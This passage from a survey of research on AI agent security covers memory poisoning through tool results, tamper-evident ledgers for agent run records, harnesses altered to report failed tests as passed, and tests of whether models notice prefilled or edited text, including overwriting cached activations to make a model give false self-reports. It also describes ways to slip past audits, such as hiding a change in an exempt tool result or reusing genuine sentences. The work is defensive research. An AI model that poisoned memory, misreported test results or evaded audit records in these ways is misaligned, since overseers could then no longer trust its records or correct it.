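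PerMIT's proofs assume that nobody alters stored entries, so they do not cover the deleted zero, where the intruder edits a rule already labeled as trusted. The edited rule would presumably keep that label, so nobody would have to confirm it. To justify the assumption, PerMIT would need to add something like ElephantAgent's comparison. ElephantAgent, however, has no step at which someone confirms what the agent writes.

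### Judging a change by its evidence

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a verifier that receives the old state, the new state and a file of evidence recording who authorised the change, which operations produced it and what information supported it. The verifier repeats the operations and applies rules about history, dates, beliefs and permissions. It then returns "valid", "invalid" or "indeterminate". A change is indeterminate if an approval is missing and invalid if an approval is contradictory. Tripwire's administrators had to make this distinction themselves whenever they found a change that nobody had told them about.

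He and Yu also prove that the new state alone can't show whether someone had permission to make a change, because people with and without permission can submit the same state. A check needs some evidence about permission, though not necessarily in the format He and Yu use.

The verifier gave the expected answer in all 1,152 test cases (240 valid, 672 invalid and 240 indeterminate). A generator produced both the cases and the expected answers from the rules the verifier is meant to follow, so the result shows that the program implements its specification. No agent ran in the experiment, and He and Yu don't claim that their verifier beats a deployed system with access to the same evidence.

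One of He and Yu's simpler comparison methods measured how similar the words of the old and new states were. They set its threshold at the value that best separated valid from invalid changes in their practice cases, about 0.99994 on a scale where 1 means identical. Even with this strict threshold, the method accepted 144 of 240 invalid changes and rejected 51 of 240 valid ones. These cases are artificial, but they support the earlier argument that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

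The verifier rejects an old state submitted as the next step in the agent's history. But old records stay valid, and He and Yu leave it to the deployer to check that a state is the latest. The design therefore still needs a reference to the latest state, kept elsewhere.

### Text that the agent saved itself

None of these digest comparisons detects in-band changes, because the system saves them before the checker records its reference digest. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory attacks, the attacker only places text in a tool result, and the memory system may save that text when the session ends.

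*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested several memory systems, each starting from five days of clean working history. The agents saved harmful content in 98% of cases on average, and it later took effect in about 60%. The two systems that saved it less often both rewrite text before storing it. *Hidden in Memory* studies fabricated facts about a user that an assistant stores after reading a document or web page. These facts may have no effect until a much later conversation. A defence can also store a harmful entry. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that learns new rules from attacks. After a real attack, it saved a rule that blocked such attacks but also kept the agent from doing legitimate work.

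Jin and colleagues tested this limit. An outside service added a harmful notice to an ordinary software advisory, and the agent read it. ElephantAgent recorded every resulting change as authorised, because every step went through the normal workflow. In another ten trials, someone with access to the machine rewrote a saved copy of the advisory between two requests, and the agent read the notice in that file. All the checks passed again, but only because the copy was an ordinary working file outside the protected state, so the reference didn't cover it. Jin and colleagues class this as an in-band attack, although the rewriting itself was an out-of-band change to stored state. An owner could protect more files, but would then get more false alarms from programs that legitimately rewrite them.

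### Snapshots before and after a run

A snapshot from before the run can at least narrow the search for a harmful entry. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) put harmful content into ordinary tasks and captured the memory before and after the agent worked on them. It used 310 cases and 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the harmful content persisted in 84.2% of cases. In 76.1%, the agent also retrieved it during a later task. It influenced the agent's decisions in 53.7% and caused the intended outside effect in 50.3%. In most of the attacks that failed after the content was in memory, the model retrieved it but didn't act on it.

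Comparing the two snapshots showed which entries were new or different. A separate model then judged whether those entries expressed the harmful content. Its judgements throughout the experiment agreed with those of two human reviewers in about 91% of sampled cases. That model had a description of what to look for, which an ordinary owner wouldn't have. After every run, the owner would have to decide which entries to question from a list of new ones, nearly all of them harmless.

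The decision is harder when the harm builds up gradually. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attack sequences. These were of four types, in which the attacker planted a chain of false entries, rewrote a policy, installed a hidden trigger or slowly shifted the agent's behaviour. The slow shifts and hidden triggers could escape tests that judged each step separately, and became apparent only in later interactions. An owner who compares each evening's memory with the previous evening's could miss a slow shift for the same reason. Comparing it with a copy from several months ago might reveal the accumulated change, but would also show the legitimate updates made since then.

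### Repairing the memory

Removing a harmful entry without damaging the rest is difficult too. Chen, Xie and colleagues asked the agents to correct their own memories without telling them what was wrong. When the harmful content had persisted, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time on average, but they did so while keeping all the required harmless memories only 56.1% of the time. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), agents repaired the memory in 93.3% of cases under one harness but only 24.0% under another.

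Jin and colleagues used the ledger for repair instead. ElephantAgent keeps an encrypted snapshot with each entry, so an auditor can examine the verified history and find where the harmful text first appeared. They used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as the auditor. It identified the correct step in all ten sessions with a harmful notice and raised no alarm in ten clean sessions. The histories were only five steps long and the notice was a plain instruction, so months of real work would be a much harder test. After each audit, ElephantAgent restored the last snapshot before the harmful text appeared and closed the old ledger so that nobody could bring the harmful version back. This discarded every later change, so the user had to re-enter any legitimate ones.

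## Experiments on altered records of a run

Someone investigating the deleted backups would probably start with the transcript of the morning's run. The harness wrote that transcript, and anyone with access to the company's disk could have edited it since. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader who didn't observe the run can tell when such a record is false, and whether an independent account of the run helps. They call a record hearsay if the harness wrote all of it.

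### The runs and their readers

The experiment used five open-source coding harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks use small artificial programs that reproduce faults from real incidents. In one, a "dry run" option that should change nothing still writes to the disk. The other six tasks are bugs from well-known Python projects. The experiment included 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 (two for each pairing of task and harness), another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

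Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records. With each record, they received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, both of which came from the researchers' software. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault in the program, decide whether the agent had fixed it, and cite passages as evidence.

Claude correctly named the fault in 91% of the first 140 runs, Gemini in 74% and DeepSeek in 81%. When the models had only the final code, the figures were 17%, 14% and 3%, so the records contained useful information.

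The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Dai and colleagues sorted the cited passages by a fixed rule that counts a tool's output as corroboration, but not the agent's own account of what it did. In one record, a tool reports that a test file is unchanged and the agent then writes that all checks pass; only the tool's report counts. Claude claimed corroboration for 87% of its citations, but only 69% had it by this rule. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the lower figures overstate the corroboration, because the harness had recorded the tool output too. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to text that the harness hadn't written.

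### What readers noticed in 115 altered records

A script altered copies of 115 finished records to imitate tampering after a run. It deleted a message from 46 of them, rewrote one in 28, and added a false one to 41, usually by copying a genuine entry and changing a detail. Early versions of the script left clues, such as copied entries without new timestamps and word counts that still included a deleted message. The researchers showed Claude the original and altered versions of each record side by side and revised the script until Claude picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 83.7%. DeepSeek still picked it 60.9% of the time, which is better than chance, so some clues probably remained.

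In the test, the readers judged altered and clean copies without knowing which was which, and so did twenty people. Three people judged each copy, and the majority verdict counted. Nobody saw both copies of the same record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Omissions noticed | Rewrites noticed | Fabrications noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
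| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini's 85% looks like the best result, but a reader who called every record altered would score 100%. What an auditor learns from an alarm depends on how much more often it occurs with altered records than with clean ones:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | altered) / P(alarm | clean).

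The last fraction is about 2 for Gemini and 9 for Claude. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records, of which 100 are altered. Gemini would flag about 85 of the altered records and about 4,130 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct. About 9% of Claude's alarms would be correct, but Claude would miss half of the altered records.

Gemini mostly seems to have been inclined to answer "altered". In the quarter of the pairs with the smallest alterations, it flagged 28 of the 29 altered copies and 24 of the 29 clean originals. This was partly because the researchers had shortened repetitive records by replacing repeated passages with placeholders. Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 clean SWE-agent records, which were full of these placeholders. Dai and colleagues estimate that the placeholders added about ten percentage points to its false-alarm rate. Without that increase, Gemini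 would still flag nearly a third of the clean records.

DeepSeek was hardly better than guessing at detecting deletions, flagging 22% of the records with a missing message and 20% of the unaltered ones. Unlike a false entry, which may contradict something else in the record, a deletion often leaves no contradiction to find. People had the most trouble with rewrites and noticed only a quarter of them.

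### A valid seal on a false record

A harness can also write something false in the first place, because of a bug or because someone has altered its code. Dai and colleagues modified aider to do this in 28 runs. In 14 of them, it never saved the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph, not written by the model, claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. A hash chain over the harness's record verified in all 28 runs.

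The hash chain correctly showed that each of these 28 records still contained what the harness had written. The records were false when written and nobody edited them afterwards, so the result is no evidence that hash chains miss later edits. For the 115 records altered after their runs, the researchers had copies made while the harness was writing. Comparing each record with its copy necessarily exposes every alteration.

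The models reading the records did little to make up for the chain's limits. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude cited the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When asked whether the record was faithful, it objected to all 14. The paragraph described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record, so a suspicious reader could find evidence of the change. But Claude also objected to 5 of 13 honest records, and it objected to only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply. DeepSeek objected to 11 of 14 honest records and 11 of 14 with the invented paragraph, so its objections did not help distinguish the two.

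### What sixteen frameworks keep

The same study also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the five harnesses from the experiment. None kept a record that an outsider could check against something the harness hadn't written. Three had a partial substitute, an append-only audit log that an auditor has to take on trust, and the other thirteen had no substitute at all.

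A finer scale was used to rate each framework's session records. Fourteen frameworks kept no lasting record, or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. The two exceptions were aider, which only adds to its chat history, and DeepSeek Harness, which computes a checksum over its own record.

Models did most of this reading. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each item three times and had to cite a real file and line for every score. A DeepSeek model repeated the whole exercise and also found no framework with an independently checkable record. The two models disagreed on only one score for this property, where DeepSeek gave aider credit for a partial substitute and Claude didn't. People re-judged that score and agreed with Claude. They also re-judged a sample of scores on other properties and agreed with Claude on 26 of 33, just short of the 80% minimum the researchers had set. The finding that no framework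 has an independently checkable record seems fairly safe, because two companies' models agree on it and a single counterexample in public code would refute it. The audit left out Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

### PeerReview and its two matching logs

Computer scientists had worked on the same problem for networks whose machines belong to different organisations. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), every machine keeps its own log, and the logs can be checked against one another. Before sending a message to machine B, machine A adds it to its log, which is a hash chain. A signs the new entry's number and digest and sends the signature with the message. B logs the arrival and returns a signature on its own new entry. Each machine now holds proof that the other has logged the message. If A later deletes the entry, A's log no longer produces the digest that A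 signed, and B can show that signature to anyone. B can't invent a message from A either, because the entry would need A's signature.

Each machine also has witnesses, which are other machines that collect its signatures and regularly request its log. They run a correct copy of the machine's software on the logged inputs and compare the outputs with those in the log, where any difference proves a fault. This works only if the machine or at least one of its witnesses follows the protocol, and if the software always produces the same output from the same input.

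Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge limits to what their method can detect. If a weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, its log will show nothing wrong, and only another station or a satellite image could reveal the error. Two dishonest machines can also hide messages they sent only to each other. If a machine doesn't answer, it may be refusing or just slow, so the other machines can suspect it but can't prove it is at fault.

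*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of several agents, traces the idea of an accountable agent record back to PeerReview. It also cites CSAR, a later system that handles software with random behaviour by logging its random choices. Without this log, a language model that samples its words would fail the replay test even when it was working correctly. According to *AUDITA*, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft for agents' audit records still assumes a single writer, although its entries are hash-chained and may carry signatures.

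### Adding a second writer

PeerReview requires every party to run its protocol and sign its messages. Dai and colleagues also use two accounts, but don't need the harness's cooperation. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they record the run at those two points. A proxy logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply it gets back, and the sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

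These entries go into a ledger outside the harness. The ledger's rows form a hash chain, and the harness can't change existing ones. A public service timestamps the latest row. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. In 300 timed calls, the proxy added a median delay of about one millisecond.

A program then divides the record and the ledger into units. A unit is one message from the model, one set of instructions to a tool, or one tool result. Let R be the units in the harness's record, L those in the ledger, and E a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. The program reports two sets:

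L \ R, the units in the ledger that are missing from the record, and

R \ (L ∪ E), the units in the record that are neither in the ledger nor exempt.

Messages in the ledger but not in the record are omissions, and those in the record but not in the ledger are fabricated or rewritten. Suppose the model wrote on the morning after the break-in that it was deleting backups older than 9 days, and someone later changed the 9 to 90 in the record to hide the cause. The ledger still has the original message, so comparing the two shows that the sentence with 9 is missing from the record and that the model never sent the sentence with 90.

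Both directions are necessary because a search for missing units finds nothing when the intruder only adds a false message. That search can also fail when a record stores the same text twice and the intruder alters one copy, because the program finds the other. In the first set of runs, this caused 12 of the search's 14 misses among alterations to the model's own messages and tool instructions.

Simply giving the readers the ledger hardly helped. Across the first 140 runs, it changed the share of faults they named by at most two percentage points. They mostly cited the agent's own words from it, and the ledger shows only that the agent produced those words, not that they are true.

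### How many alterations the comparison found

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions. The table's last column counts clean records for which the program reported an added or changed unit.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs with falsehoods written during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude's runs, comparing each altered copy with its original | 98 of 115 | Not applicable |
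| DeepSeek's runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5's runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5's runs on the other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

For the runs driven by Claude, the program could see the clean original and ignore anything odd that appeared in both copies. A real auditor has only one record and doesn't know whether it is clean, so for DeepSeek's runs the program read each record alone. It found 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions.

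The false-alarm count for those runs depends on which exemptions are applied. The program flagged 37 of 115 clean runs with only the three exemptions that the researchers had named before reading the records. It flagged one with the full list, part of which they wrote after seeing the alarms. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's last tool result often goes into the record but never back to the model, since the run is already over. The model side of the ledger therefore doesn't contain that result. The researchers had exempted such results for one harness and later extended the exemption to two more. This correction is sensible, but the figure of one in 115 proves little by itself because anyone can reach a low count by exempting whatever caused an alarm.

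The researchers used GPT-5.5's runs to address this problem. They committed the rules and exemptions to their code repository before the first run. The program flagged none of the 84 clean records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. It found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. To check that the rules weren't too loose to raise an alarm, the researchers also compared the clean records with the ledgers of other runs. The program flagged all 199 of them, including those from DeepSeek's runs.

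These results are strong for the harnesses tested, but they are weaker evidence about harnesses the program hasn't been used on. Each record format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines, and the 37 early alarms suggest that a new format would produce many false alarms until someone learned how it works. Opencode keeps its record in a database, and the preregistered scoring script found only three of eight omissions in the exported text. After the researchers decoded the export properly, the same comparison found all eight, which the table includes.

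In the main GPT-5.5 test, the rewrite that went undetected changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool result. The exemption covers this text, so an intruder could disguise a failed final test there without the message comparison detecting it. The process log would still show that the test had failed, but not what it had printed.

The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to evade the comparison. It never succeeded with newly written text. It could succeed by reusing genuine sentences, but not after the researchers tightened the matching rule.

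### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The program also found units missing from 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent. These omissions were real. GPT-5.5 had made 412 tool calls under SWE-agent, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved records of 19 runs. The omissions in 15 of those runs met the program's thresholds for reporting.

SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model made several at once, and 14 because they included a setting it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained. After each rejection, it sent the model an error message and asked it to try again, but saved neither the rejected call nor the error. An auditor reading the record would therefore think the agent had got its instructions right the first time.

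Dai and colleagues found that 33 of their 395 unaltered records had a missing or mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent had produced 31 of the 33. Events can therefore go missing in ordinary use, and no seal can reveal this. Like a changed digest, a gap between the ledger and the record does not prove an attack.

### When the model receives the same falsehood

The ledger of model traffic can't reveal a false input that the other records share. If the harness gives the model a false tool result and writes the same result in its own record, the proxy logs it too, and all three accounts match.

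The researchers altered mini-SWE-agent so that whenever the task's main test failed, the harness replaced the output with a convincing report of success. Neither the model nor the record received the real output. The harness replaced output in 11 of 14 runs. Comparing the record with the model traffic did not reveal the replacements, because the false text was in both.

Only the processes' exit codes showed that the record was false. An exit code is the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends, normally zero for success and another number for failure. The sandbox had logged these codes directly from the operating system, so the harness couldn't change them. In all 11 runs, the log contained a failure code for a test that the record listed as passed. The same check found no mismatches in 14 ordinary runs.

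The agents fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false reports. The other two runs show how a second account can mislead a reader who trusts it too much. From the harness's record alone, Claude correctly concluded that the fault remained in both. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed both, apparently because the false output now seemed to have independent support.

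An exit code can be used to detect a failed test reported as a pass, but not a harness that changes a customer's name in a search result, because the search succeeds either way. To catch that change, the second writer would have to record the tool's output before the harness received it.

### The model provider's copies

The database stops the harness from changing old rows, but the operator, meaning whoever runs the sandbox, can still remove that protection and rewrite the ledger. To check the ledger for the 84 GPT-5.5 runs against a copy outside the operator's control, the researchers downloaded the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and running the comparison on the provider's copies gave the same findings for all 84 runs.

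Such copies may not always be available. The researchers retrieved these within 24 hours. In the later runs, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. All of those matched too, but the remaining calls had no outside copy to check against. The provider also sees only the model traffic, so it couldn't have supplied the exit codes that exposed the disguised test failures.

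### Limits of the experiments

The comparison assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the early runs, the harness could have violated this assumption, because it had access to a database account that could add false rows in the sandbox's name. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two writers separate accounts and confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The same confinement seems much harder to maintain for a company's agent that legitimately uses email, cloud storage and a dozen web services than for one that repairs a small program.

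The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, including the user's request, so an intruder could change what the user appears to have asked for without the program raising an alarm. An auditor who suspected this could check the complete requests in the proxy's log.

No run lasted more than seven minutes. An agent that works for days may summarise its own history, start other agents and run into errors that never occurred in these tests, and each of these could create new differences between the record and the ledger. Longer runs would also take more storage. The ledger needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the program keeps each version.

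All the runs also had a single operator, the research team, and Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. In a dispute over deleted backups, the operator would usually be the company that runs the agent, which may have reasons to alter the record. A ledger on that company's servers can expose a faulty harness or an intruder who had access only to the transcript. To detect changes made by the company itself, the auditor would need the provider's copies, and a company that runs the model on its own hardware has no outside provider to supply them.

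## Experiments that ask a model whether its own output was altered

Suppose a company has no ledger of the morning's run, only a saved transcript in which someone has changed the model's "9 days" to "90 days". An operator could reload the transcript and ask the model whether it wrote that sentence. Unlike the models in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, which read other agents' records, this model would be checking its own transcript, and it might have evidence about its own words that an outside reader lacks.

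Researchers often test this by prefilling. They write part of the model's reply themselves, and the model continues from there as if the words were its own. Other tests alter a whole earlier reply or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

A model could recognise altered text by its style, if the wording or layout differs from what it usually produces. It could also look for inconsistencies, such as a conclusion that contradicts the steps before it. An outside reader with enough samples of the model's writing could use both of these clues. A third clue is inside the model, in its activations, which are lists of numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word as it reads. The model caches some of these numbers to avoid recomputing them. The activations for the user's question can already reflect the answer the model is about to give, so the model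 could compare what it cached with the answer now in the transcript.

### Words the model did not mean to say

Recent work on the internal clue builds on an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a randomly chosen word. When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually said it was an accident.

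Lindsey then repeated the test on 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, this time adding a pattern of activations representing the forced word while the model read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same pattern after the forced word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model therefore relied at least partly on activations from before its reply, not only on whether the word suited the sentence.

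One-word replies are very different from an agent's transcript, and Lindsey calls the abilities described in the paper highly unreliable. Later studies used longer edits, counted false alarms, and examined whether models were recognising their own text or reacting to something else about it.

### How often models notice altered text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between everyday options such as tea and coffee. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then altered the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a whole earlier reply, so that it favoured the other option. Finally, they asked the model whether all of the text was its own.

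In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains of thought that four open models had written for difficult science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They told the models that someone might have changed the reasoning and asked whether this had happened.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested prefills that attackers use to get harmful answers. They ran ten open models on 1,085 harmful requests and followed each reply with Lindsey's question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

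*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models remark on tampering without being asked about it. As a model wrote its answer to a factual question, software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Three other models then judged whether the model had remarked on the odd word in its answer. Each of 19 models went through 10,100 trials. These replacements differ from an edit made after the run because the model continued writing after each one.

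| Study | Altered text noticed | False alarms | Result expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Claude Opus 4.5) | 9% to 35%, depending on the edit | 0% | Balanced accuracy of 50%; the model reached 55% to 68% |
| Napa and colleagues | Overall accuracy mostly a little above 50% | Counted within the accuracy | Accuracy of 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | On average, models disowned 74.7% of prefilled replies | Vary by model; about 13% for Qwen3-14B | The same rate of disowning for prefilled and ordinary replies |
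| Cetoli | 1% to 46% of answers remarked on the odd word | Not measured | No fixed level |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of altered texts that the model flags and the share of unaltered texts that it passes:

½ × [P(flag | altered) + 1 − P(flag | unaltered)].

A model that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. Opus 4.5 did better, but even in its best condition it missed about two-thirds of the alterations. It did worst when the researchers had replaced a whole earlier reply, which is the closest match to someone editing a transcript after a run. Four of the eight models almost never flagged anything.

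These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. Wang and colleagues normally demanded an immediate answer. When they let Opus 4.5 reason first, its balanced accuracy at detecting altered reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. For altered earlier replies, its accuracy rose from near chance to around 70% when it could reason first or had a detailed description of how such tampering works. An operator could easily provide both, so the figures in the table probably understate how well this model can detect tampering.

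Napa and colleagues found less encouraging results. Even when they deleted the second half of a chain of thought, or replaced all of it with another model's, the models' accuracy at detecting the change was often statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Without the warning about possible changes, the models performed at chance. The companies behind the leading closed models don't let outsiders edit those models' chains of thought, so this test provides little evidence about them.

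### What the models react to

Wang and colleagues had another model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave when it flagged altered text. For altered reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible marker that opens a reasoning section. The researchers had added this marker because they couldn't edit the model's hidden reasoning. The best detection rate in their study therefore comes partly from the test method. An intruder who edits a saved transcript would have no reason to add such a marker.

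For altered openings, 77% of the explanations mentioned style and 57% mentioned claims that didn't suit an AI, such as having tasted a snack. Style matters less when the model wrote the false text itself, as it had in the main test. Having another model rephrase the text multiplied the odds of detection by almost five for Opus 4.5 and by about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. An intruder could therefore reduce the differences in style by having the same model write the false passage. A small edit, such as changing 9 to 90, also leaves hardly any style to judge.

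In longer records, models often mistook other differences for evidence of authorship. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding runs from other models' but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 was also more likely to identify a coding run as its own if the run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all coding runs as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. In one part of the experiment, the software that reloaded messages had inserted hidden formatting tags. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results. A harness that only reformats old transcripts could presumably cause false alarms in the same way.

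A model's special knowledge of its own thinking doesn't seem to help much either. Napa and colleagues found no significant difference between how well models detected changes in their own chains of thought and in other models'. When told that one step had changed and asked which, models found an irrelevant added step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the general-knowledge questions, but located a deleted or reworded step only a few per cent of the time. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the added step was on topic but didn't follow from the others. The models mostly seem to notice text that looks out of place, as an outside reader would.

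With harmful prefills, the content itself is a strong clue. Nguyen and colleagues measured a recognition gap,

Δ = P(claims the reply | ordinary) − P(claims the reply | prefilled).

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, identifying 86.8% of its ordinary replies as its own and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap. The main comparison used only requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused. The two replies therefore differed in content as well as authorship, and a model could tell them apart just by labeling anything it would normally refuse to write as not its own.

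Two further tests suggest that this accounts for much of the gap. When the prefill was harmless text of the same length, the gap nearly disappeared for the Qwen models but remained for the Gemma models. The researchers also removed the pattern of activations most closely tied to refusing requests from six models, which brought the gap to within six percentage points of zero in all of them. Removing random patterns also closed part of the gap in four of the six, so refusal isn't the whole explanation. The altered backup rule would be hard to catch this way, because developers don't train models to refuse to mention 90 days.

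A model can also return to its usual opinion without reporting that anything is wrong. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials with an altered earlier reply. An auditor might take such a reversal as a hint that the reply was altered, but a model can also change its mind about something it really wrote.

### Overwriting the cached intention

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested directly whether a model compares its answer with a cached intention, and what happens when someone replaces that intention. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and eight pairs of questions. In one pair, the open question was to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the specific question was to describe haggis. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer, examine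 its answer and then judge whether the beginning was its own.

To test whether they could hide a real alteration, the researchers asked the open question and started the model's answer with a few words about haggis. In the five subject areas where such short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that its answer had been prefilled. The researchers then overwrote the cached activations for the open question with those for the question about haggis. This gave the model a cached intention to write about haggis, and the probability of that verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

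To produce a false report, the researchers let the model choose its own food and added nothing to its answer. The model correctly reported no prefilling. When they overwrote the cached activations with those for the haggis question, the cached intention no longer matched the food in the answer, and the model wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. This worked in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to begin overwriting.

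The model appears to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The researchers overwrote the cache after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to examine the text. This changed the verdict, even though the answer and the activations already cached for it stayed the same.

The model's report depends on whether the text of the answer fits the cached intention. Someone who can write to the cache can replace that intention with one that fits a false answer or conflicts with a genuine one. The model has no separate copy of the original intention to check against. The experiments show that a working model has the same weakness as a digest kept beside the file it protects. Forging the intention is also easier than forging a digest on another machine, because the intruder only has to run the model on a different question.

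The experiment used one fairly old model and simple questions, so the method may not work as cleanly on a current agent with a long history. The attack also requires write access to the running model's memory. A company that hosts its own model has that access, but someone who can only edit transcripts doesn't.

Editing the transcript may be enough, though. A new session that reloads only text has to recompute the model's cached state from that text. If the original question is intact and the model's weights are the same, the activations for that question should be practically the same, so the model may still recover some of its intention. If the intruder has rewritten the question to suit the false answer, the new activations will presumably suit it too, which is essentially the state that Asvin G. and Lindsey created by hand. The session also computes new activations for everything after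 the edit, based on the altered text, and the activations from when the model wrote the original are lost.

A memory file gives the model even less to check against, since the conversation that led to a note is usually absent when the agent loads it. In the backup example, if the transcript still includes the memory file's text with a 9, any careful reader could notice that the altered sentence contradicts it. An intruder can remove the contradiction by changing both figures.

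### Questions that invite a "yes"

A model may report tampering just because the question suggests it. This objection arose from another of Lindsey's experiments, in which Claude models had to report whether a concept had been injected into their activations. In the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

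*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. After correction for the model's usual preference for "no", its apparent accuracy reached 97.3%. The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections pushed the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount as in the original test. Across 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the model's answers gave no evidence that it had detected anything. Trials without an injection couldn't have revealed this bias towards "yes", because the injection itself caused it.

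Lindsey also asked unrelated questions, and the injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to them more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also argues against a general bias. It found that an injected concept activates some early features in the network, which then suppress later features that favour the default answer "no". The bias therefore explains the small model's result but probably not every model's. The same study found that removing refusal-related patterns improved the detection of injected concepts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that doing so nearly eliminated the recognition gap for harmful prefills. Noticing a disturbance in the activations and disowning a harmful answer are therefore probably different abilities.

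One remedy is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, and the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers made the injection in later layers of the network. An operator could likewise ask which sentence in a transcript is false, but this may not work well, since models did poorly at locating deleted and reworded steps.

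The wording can also push a model towards "no". When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models denied it almost every time, whether or not there had been a prefill. Several of the same models had disowned most prefilled replies when asked whether they had meant them. Additional training widened the gap on the question about intention in all six models with 8 billion parameters or more, but it didn't improve results on the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful prefill. For either bias, a tester needs to ask the same question about unaltered replies and compare the rates.

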